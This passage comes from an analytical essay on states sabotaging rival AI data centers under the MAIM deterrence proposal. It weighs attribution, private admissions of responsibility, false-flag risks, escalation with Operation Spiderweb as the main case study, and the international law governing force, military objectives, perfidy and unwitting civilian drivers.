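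The essay published by MIRI starts from deterrence theory instead. Its checklist includes a line that the deterring state can communicate clearly and a threat that is credible in both capability and will. An anonymous attack proves that somebody has the capability, but the target does not know who is willing to use it or what would satisfy them. The essay also cites a claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections of a rival's AI projects. A state that is hiding its role cannot offer to stop the attacks in exchange for inspections.

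Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage deters no matter who is behind it. This is right about the damage, which the target's owner suffers whoever the attacker is. But the reply does not cover the early attacks that they want states to use as warnings, because the owner has to know who a warning comes from.

The target may be able to tell who sent the warning without being told. If China had said for years that it would not tolerate fully automated AI research, and a fire broke out soon after an American company began it, Washington would conclude that China was responsible. But whatever lets the target recognize the warning also lets it identify the attacker, so the attacker loses deniability. MAIM's advice that states announce their red lines and escalation ladders in advance makes secrecy even harder, because a government with a published policy of sabotage will be the first suspect after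 any such fire.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that ambiguity can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian aircraft near NATO airspace, whose pilots cannot know exactly what would get them shot down. In both examples, rivals are unsure what would trigger a response but know who would carry it out.

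The MIRI essay describes tabletop exercises, in which its author took part, where players acting for the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. The sabotage slowed both sides but did not stop development in any of the exercises described. This is weak evidence, because there were few games and the players risked nothing, but it fits the idea that secret attacks slow a rival without persuading it to stop.

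### Telling only the rival

A sponsor could try to get some of both benefits by admitting the attack privately. It would deny involvement in public while telling the victim's government, through diplomats or intelligence officers, what it had done and what would make it stop. The victim's leaders would get the warning and could still avoid a public confrontation.

China may already have privately signaled responsibility for a cyber operation against the United States. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had responded to American complaints about the Volt Typhoon intrusions into US infrastructure at a secret meeting in Geneva the previous December. Their remarks were indirect, but the Americans present took them as a tacit admission and a warning about US support for Taiwan. China continued to deny publicly that it had any role.

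The meeting shows that the method is possible but has two weaknesses. The Chinese remarks were vague enough that the Americans had to interpret them, which is risky if the message is meant to set a limit. A newspaper also reported the supposedly private exchange within four months. That leak was merely embarrassing, because Volt Typhoon had not destroyed anything. If China privately admitted to burning down an American data center and the admission leaked, the president would have to explain why he had kept it from the public.

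| | Secret attack | Private admission | Public claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can delay the program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warns the rival's leaders | Only if they guess correctly | Yes, if the message is clear | Yes |
| Warns other governments | Hardly | Not unless it leaks | Yes |
| Lets the victim stay silent | Yes, while the evidence is unclear | Yes, until it leaks | Hardly |
| Gives the victim proof | No | Possibly | Yes |

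A private admission can also give the victim evidence against the sponsor. To be believed, the sponsor may have to reveal something only the attacker would know, and the victim can then publish it whenever that becomes useful. The sponsor has to trust its rival not to do this when relations between them are at their worst. Enemies have kept secret understandings before. In 1962 Kennedy promised Khrushchev that American missiles would leave Turkey, and both governments kept the promise quiet for years. But the two leaders had just agreed on a way out of a crisis, while the sponsor would be admitting to one attack and threatening another.

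### Blame for someone else's attack

A state that wants to use sabotage as a warning risks being blamed for damage it did not cause. Data centers catch fire by accident, and extremists have their own reasons to attack them. If a fire breaks out during a dispute over AI, the rival may take it as a warning and respond. The state would then have to deny involvement, and the rival could not tell its denial from a false one.

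A third country could exploit this. Delaney points out that Russia has its own motive to sabotage American AI. A Russian attack that Washington blamed on Beijing would slow the leader in AI and set Russia's two larger competitors against each other. In the earlier example, where American officials put Russia's share of the suspicion at 29 percent, they would be more likely than not to blame the wrong country if Russia had done it.

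Governments have tried to stage attacks that others would be blamed for. In 1954 Israeli military intelligence had a group of Egyptian Jews plant firebombs at American and British-owned sites in Egypt. It wanted Egyptians to be blamed, so that Britain would see the country as unstable and keep its troops at the Suez Canal. Egyptian police caught the group, and the scandal, known as the Lavon affair, troubled Israeli politics for years. The case is a reminder that an attacker who wants to shift blame will find the most obvious suspect the most convenient to frame.

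Private admissions could reduce this danger. Washington learns nothing from Beijing's denials if Beijing denies everything. But if Beijing had privately admitted to its earlier attacks, American officials would have some reason to believe it when it said it had not caused the latest fire. A single discovered lie would destroy that credibility, and a government suspected of starting a war would be strongly tempted to lie.

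## Retaliation, escalation and the law

A government that thinks it knows who attacked it still has to decide how hard to hit back. Its leaders would know less about what was happening during an attack from inside the country than during a missile strike, so they may not see it as milder, even though it uses small charges, kills few people and looks nothing like the start of a nuclear war.

| What the victim's leaders need to know | Missile strike | Attack from inside |
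|---|---|---|
| Whether it is nuclear | Often unclear until the missile lands | Almost certainly not |
| How big it is | Radar and satellites give an early count | Unclear, perhaps for days |
| Whether it is over | Yes, unless sensors detect more launches | Unclear until police have searched |
| How long they have to decide | Minutes, if the missiles might be nuclear | Hours or days |

The extra time is probably the biggest advantage, because leaders who don't have to decide within minutes can check the facts and telephone the other capital. Low casualties also reduce the pressure to retaliate. The only person known to have died in Spiderweb was Vasily Pytikov, the driver of the truck that exploded in the Amur region, according to *Free but not quite yet* (2026), a report by the independent Russian outlet Mediazona.

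A covert attack is more dangerous when the government under attack does not know its size. If drones launched from a truck burned a data center in Texas, officials could not rule out that another truck was parked near a bomber base or a command bunker. They might put nuclear forces on alert, and the rival might do the same. The attack would also show that foreign agents had worked in the country for months without the police catching them. That would be more embarrassing than failing to stop a missile, because nobody expects air defenses to stop every one, and an embarrassed government may want to retaliate publicly.

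### Russia's response to Spiderweb

Russia's defense ministry called Spiderweb a "terrorist attack". After a phone call of about 75 minutes with Putin on June 4, 2025, Donald Trump reported that Putin had said "very strongly" that he would have to respond. At a televised meeting that day, Putin accused Ukraine's leaders of terrorism over explosions at railway bridges, which had killed seven people, but did not dwell on Spiderweb's attack on Russian bomber aircraft.

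On the night of June 5 Russia launched about 450 drones and missiles at Ukraine. Russia's defense ministry described the attack as a response to Ukrainian terrorism. Three nights later Russia launched nearly 500. These were among the largest raids of the war up to then, but Russia had also launched about 480 in the hours before Spiderweb, according to the Ukrainian air force. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the later bombardment was retaliation.

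Some Russian commentators suggested that the attack could justify a nuclear response under the country's nuclear doctrine, which Putin had revised in November 2024. The doctrine allows nuclear use if an enemy attack on critically important sites disrupts the ability of Russia's nuclear forces to respond. The loss of 11 bombers did not disrupt that ability, because Russia keeps most of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles and submarines. The doctrine also covers a mass launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross the Russian border. Read literally, that could include a big drone raid from Ukraine but not Spiderweb, whose drones took off inside Russia. A government that wanted to escalate would probably have done so despite this wording, but Russia kept to conventional weapons.

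Analysts disagreed about how much the bombers' nuclear role mattered. American University's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider Web Upended Traditional Rules of War* describes a gap in Russia's nuclear capabilities, though it relies partly on Kyiv's early damage claims. Open Nuclear Network, which works on reducing nuclear risk, expected the attack to have almost no effect on the course of the war. It thought Putin might present the attack as further proof that Ukraine's ties to the West threatened Russia's existence, which would make him less willing to compromise.

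The choice of target probably helped to limit the risk of escalation. Russia regularly used the bombers to fire missiles at Ukraine, so Kyiv had an obvious reason to attack them that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. *Operation Spider's Web* (2025), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, calls the operation perfectly legal but sees possible objections to attacks on missile submarines or intercontinental missiles, which Russia does not use in the war. Moscow would also have been more likely to see such an attack as an attempt to weaken its nuclear deterrent.

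### Two nuclear powers at peace

Spiderweb is poor evidence of how the United States would respond to a Chinese attack on an American data center in peacetime. Russia and Ukraine had already been at war for more than three years when Spiderweb took place. Russia was bombing Ukrainian cities almost every night, which left it few conventional ways to escalate, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons with which to answer Russian retaliation. A Chinese attack could start a war between two nuclear powers, and the United States would have many unused options, any of which could lead to further escalation. That might make Washington more cautious than Moscow was, or it might produce a much larger change in its behavior.

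India and Pakistan are a closer comparison. Both have nuclear weapons, and they were not at open war in April 2025, when gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any role. Two weeks later India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan, and the two countries fought with missiles, drones and artillery for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire.

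India's responses to such attacks grew more forceful over time. It did not use military force after the Mumbai attacks of 2008, which killed 166 people. But it sent soldiers into Pakistani-controlled territory after an attack in 2016, and bombers into Pakistan in 2019. Those attackers set out to kill people, while an attack on a data center might kill nobody, so a government might respond to it more mildly. Even so, these cases show that a nuclear-armed country may answer an attack from inside its territory with long-range strikes, even if the other side denies responsibility.

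The United States might do the same because it would have bombers and cruise missiles ready but probably no drones hidden near a Chinese data center. Retaliating against a similar target could therefore mean a missile strike on the Chinese mainland, even though China's own attack used no missiles.

The president would have milder options, such as sanctions, cyberattacks or expelling diplomats. These might seem enough if the attack had burned one hall at one site, but they would probably look inadequate if officials believed it had ended the United States' lead in a technology that could decide the balance of power. An attacker therefore faces a trade-off, because the attacks least likely to start a war also delay an AI program least.

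The damage may also affect countries outside the dispute. *Clouds of war*, published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), points out that the computing one country's military relies on may be spread across neutral states. An attacker trying to cut it off might have to strike several of them, which would widen the conflict.

### Self-defense or coercion

MAIM's supporters think a victim in this position would have brought the attack on itself. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), criticizes MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja quote it as calling the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression." They see the bid for total dominance as the coercive act, and think a rival that threatens to sabotage it is only trying to preserve a balance of power.

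The case for calling the sabotage of a data center self-defense is stronger if superintelligence would be as dangerous as feared. A rival that waited for an actual attack might then be unable to defend itself. It could lose its independence permanently, whereas burning a data center does limited damage that the owner can repair. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect norms to change as governments grasp the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

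The critics can answer that a developer has attacked nobody. The state making the threat decides for itself what counts as a bid for dominance, and it relies on intelligence that may be wrong about chips that could equally be used to design drugs. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a government could mistake a rival's normal activity for a threat and carry out unnecessary sabotage. A developer that expects its rival to build superintelligence can also call its own project self-defense, which gives each side a justification for doing what the other most fears.

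Rehman and colleagues raise a more practical objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A developer loses its program whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is sabotaged, so it may as well keep going and hope that the saboteurs fail. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still steer developers toward less dangerous methods and force them to spend money on protection. This reply is good if governments threaten only particular methods, such as fully automated AI research, but weak if they threaten any advanced project.

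Some critics have proposed alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favors mutual restraint and assurances together with greater resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the American AI industry resilient enough to discourage attacks on it. A government can pursue resilience without threatening anyone. But a rival that fears American superintelligence would be more alarmed by a project that could survive sabotage, which is why the MAIM proposal advises against some kinds of hardening.

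The disagreement is mainly about whether building superintelligence resembles preparing an attack or merely becoming more powerful. International law has usually treated the two very differently.

### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against each other. The ban makes no exception for small weapons or for weapons already in the country, so blowing up part of a foreign data center breaks it unless the attacker has a legal justification. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that a threat of force is unlawful if carrying it out would be. A government may therefore lawfully make MAIM's threats only if it may lawfully commit the sabotage.

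The main exception to the UN Charter's ban on force is Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Ukraine can rely on it because Russia invaded. A state that attacks a data center in peacetime would have to argue that it may use force before it is attacked. Many lawyers accept this if an attack is imminent. They often cite an American formula from the 1840s, which required the need for self-defense to be so urgent that it left no time for deliberation. Far fewer accept preventive force against a danger that may emerge later. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and called it self-defense, every member of the Security Council, including the United States, voted to condemn the attack.

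A superintelligence project would be hard to fit into even the looser versions of the rule. Some lawyers would let a state act when it has its last chance to defend itself, even if the attack is some way off. But they generally also want evidence that the other side intends to attack, and a training run is not evidence of that. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most projections allow months to years between the start of fully automated research and superintelligence, which leaves time for deliberation.

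Secrecy further weakens the legal argument. Article 51 requires states to report measures of self-defense to the Security Council immediately, and a state that denies its role in an attack cannot report it.

The victim's right to respond is also disputed. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, are armed attacks. The United States has long maintained that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defense. Both positions would probably allow self-defense if an attack ruined a campus, but they might differ if it damaged only a few server rooms.

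Force in self-defense must also be necessary and proportionate, and its purpose must be to stop attacks rather than punish them. A state has a weaker case for striking back once an attack is over. After an attack launched from inside its territory, however, it could plausibly argue that more drones might still be hidden there. The attacker's concealment would then help the state justify a response, as long as it had good evidence of who was behind the attack.

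### Whose acts count as the state's

A state is legally responsible for sabotage it hires people to commit. The standard rules are in articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. A state is responsible for the acts of its own agencies, even when their officers exceed or disobey orders. It is also responsible for the acts of private people who follow its instructions or are under its direction or control. If China paid American criminals to burn a particular data center, China would be legally responsible for the attack.

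Under these rules, the reported dispute inside Ukraine's leadership over Nord Stream would not relieve Ukraine of responsibility, because a state is responsible for what a general does in his official capacity, even against the president's orders.

Lawyers disagree more about groups that a state supports but does not direct. The ICJ asks whether the state had effective control of the particular operation. The UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test of overall control for organized armed groups. If a government gave money and drones to foreign anti-AI extremists and let them choose their own targets, it could escape responsibility for their attack under the ICJ's test but perhaps not under the tribunal's. Supplying them would still break other rules.

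### When a data center is a military objective

The law of armed conflict applies once states are fighting, regardless of who started the war or whether starting it was lawful. It allows attacks only on military objectives. *The Kerch Strait Bridge Attack, Retaliation, and International Law*, published in Articles of War by West Point's law-of-war institute, quotes the definition of a military objective in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. That definition binds Russia and Ukraine and reflects customary law. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes "an effective contribution to military action" and if destroying it at that time offers a definite military advantage.

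A bomber passes this test by its nature. A data center usually looks the same whether it processes payroll or military intelligence, so everything depends on who uses it. Iran's Revolutionary Guards justified their strikes on Amazon by saying that the sites supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities", according to Hickey, Glick and colleagues (2026), in *In the Line of Fire*. Experts have drawn different conclusions:

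- The Intercept (2026) found it unclear whether the sites served military users, civilian ones or both, but reports that, according to legal scholars, a cloud on which a military runs can become a target.
- Vincent Boulanin, a Swedish-based researcher on military technology, told Euronews (2026) that the sites were very likely purely civilian and the strike therefore unlawful.
- ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) accepts that commercial data centers can be military objectives in some circumstances, but thinks the public record does not settle whether these strikes were lawful.
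- SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, says that data centers should not count as lawful targets at all, and wants governments and companies to take precautions so that they don't become targets.

Most of this disagreement is about facts that only Amazon and its customers know, but SMEX's position concerns both how the rule applies and what it should be.

It is harder to say whether an AI training campus is a military objective. It may well be one if an army uses the models trained there to plan operations in the current war. But under MAIM, the reason for attacking it is what a future model might do, and lawyers generally don't count a speculative advantage as the definite one the law requires. The United States takes a broader view of military objectives than most countries and includes objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight, such as oil exports. An attacker could try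 to use that view to justify striking an American AI company whose revenue and technology support the war effort.

### Civilians who depend on the site

An attack on a military objective is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. An attack on a data center could harm its staff and perhaps patients in a distant hospital that relies on its servers.

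Lawyers disagree about which losses count. The rule covers deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects. The Tallinn Manual, a leading study of how the law applies to cyber operations, reports that many of its experts did not regard data as an object. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) worries that this view would leave essential civilian records unprotected. If data is not an object, the customer data that Amazon could not recover would carry little weight. Patient deaths caused by a hospital outage would clearly count, but a bank outage might be treated only as an inconvenience.

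The two main tests can therefore favor different targets. A cloud region that runs military systems is more likely to be a military objective, but an attack on it may harm millions of civilian users. A campus that only trains models has few outside users to harm, but its contribution to military action may be too indirect. Small drones would probably kill fewer people than a large warhead, which makes their use easier to justify legally, but less so if the attacker endangers bystanders by launching them from truck stops.

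### Civilian trucks and unwitting drivers

Ukraine's use of trucks raises the question of perfidy. The law allows ruses of war, as Articles of War's *I Spy* (2025) notes, citing the Hague Regulations of 1907. But the law forbids killing or injuring an enemy by convincing him that the law protects the attacker, for example as a civilian, and then betraying that belief. Additional Protocol I extends the ban to capturing an enemy.

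Articles of War's *Operation Spider Web and Instrumentalizing Civilian Objects* (2025) considers the Russian aircraft clearly lawful targets and finds the law surprisingly permissive about using civilian objects to attack them. A military may use a civilian truck, but the truck then becomes a military objective that the enemy can attack. The post largely leaves the question of perfidy to others, but notes that such deception may fall entirely outside the ban on it. Even if the ban applies, Ukraine has a good defense, because Spiderweb destroyed aircraft and is not known to have killed or injured any Russian soldiers.

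That defense may be incomplete. Some of the drones could have killed a crew or a guard. Articles of War's *Deception and the Law of Armed Conflict* says it is unclear whether Additional Protocol I covers failed attempts, though the Hague Regulations do.

A recent American dispute shows that lawyers disagree about when disguise is lawful. In September 2025 the United States attacked a suspected drug boat, reportedly from an aircraft that looked civilian. Duke University's *Perfidious planes?* (2026) argues that a civilian appearance is lawful as long as the attacker's true status becomes clear before the attack begins, even if only moments before. Geoffrey Corn, a former military lawyer, told Salon (2026) that the critical question is whether there was a credible reason for using an unmarked aircraft other than exploiting its apparent civilian status. Spiderweb might pass the first test, since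 nobody would mistake a swarm of armed drones for civilians, but it would struggle with the second, because Ukraine chose cabins on trucks for their harmless appearance.

The US military's law-of-war manual is more lenient toward sabotage. It lists pretending to be a civilian and then attacking as a possible example of perfidy, but not pretending to be one in order to spy or commit sabotage, as The Federalist (2026), a conservative magazine, points out. Just Security, a law journal, raises the separate problem that only military aircraft may carry out attacks in war. It is debatable whether small drones flown by a security service count as military aircraft.

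Even when a ruse is lawful for the state, its agents may be executed for carrying it out. In June 1942, German submarines landed eight saboteurs in the United States with orders to attack aluminum plants and other industry. The FBI caught the others after one gave himself up, and six died in the electric chair. The Supreme Court ruled that enemies who came secretly and without uniforms to destroy property could be tried by a military commission instead of being treated as ordinary prisoners of war.

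Spiderweb's drivers, by contrast, did not know what they were carrying. A civilian loses protection from attack only while taking a direct part in the fighting. Under the ICRC's guidance, a driver who does not know there is a bomb in his vehicle keeps this protection, although the vehicle is a lawful target. Ukraine nevertheless put the drivers in danger without their consent, and Pytikov died. Articles of War raises the possibility of human shielding but does not pursue it. Shielding would be hard to prove, since Ukraine seems to have wanted the drivers for transport and cover rather than to deter Russian fire.

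Russia arrested the surviving truck drivers, Mikhail Ryumin, Andrey Merkuryev, Alexander Zaytsev and Sergey Kanurin, all from Chelyabinsk, and charged them with terrorism and trafficking in explosives as part of an organized group. According to The Insider's *Court frees drivers whose trucks were used in Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb attacks* (2026), the case file filled more than 90 volumes, and investigators put the damage at 2 billion rubles, or about $24 million. That is less than 1 percent of Ukraine's estimate. The men said they were patriots who had called the police and tried to shoot down the drones.

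In September 2026 a senior prosecutor refused to approve the indictment, because investigators had no direct evidence against the drivers and too little circumstantial evidence. The investigators appealed to the prosecutor general and asked to keep the men in custody longer, but on September 16 the Moscow City Court released all four after more than 15 months in detention. A defense lawyer confirmed the release to Mediazona and called it only "the first battle", since the criminal case remained open. The court banned the men from using the internet or talking to one another, and they had to stay in Moscow in case investigators summoned them.
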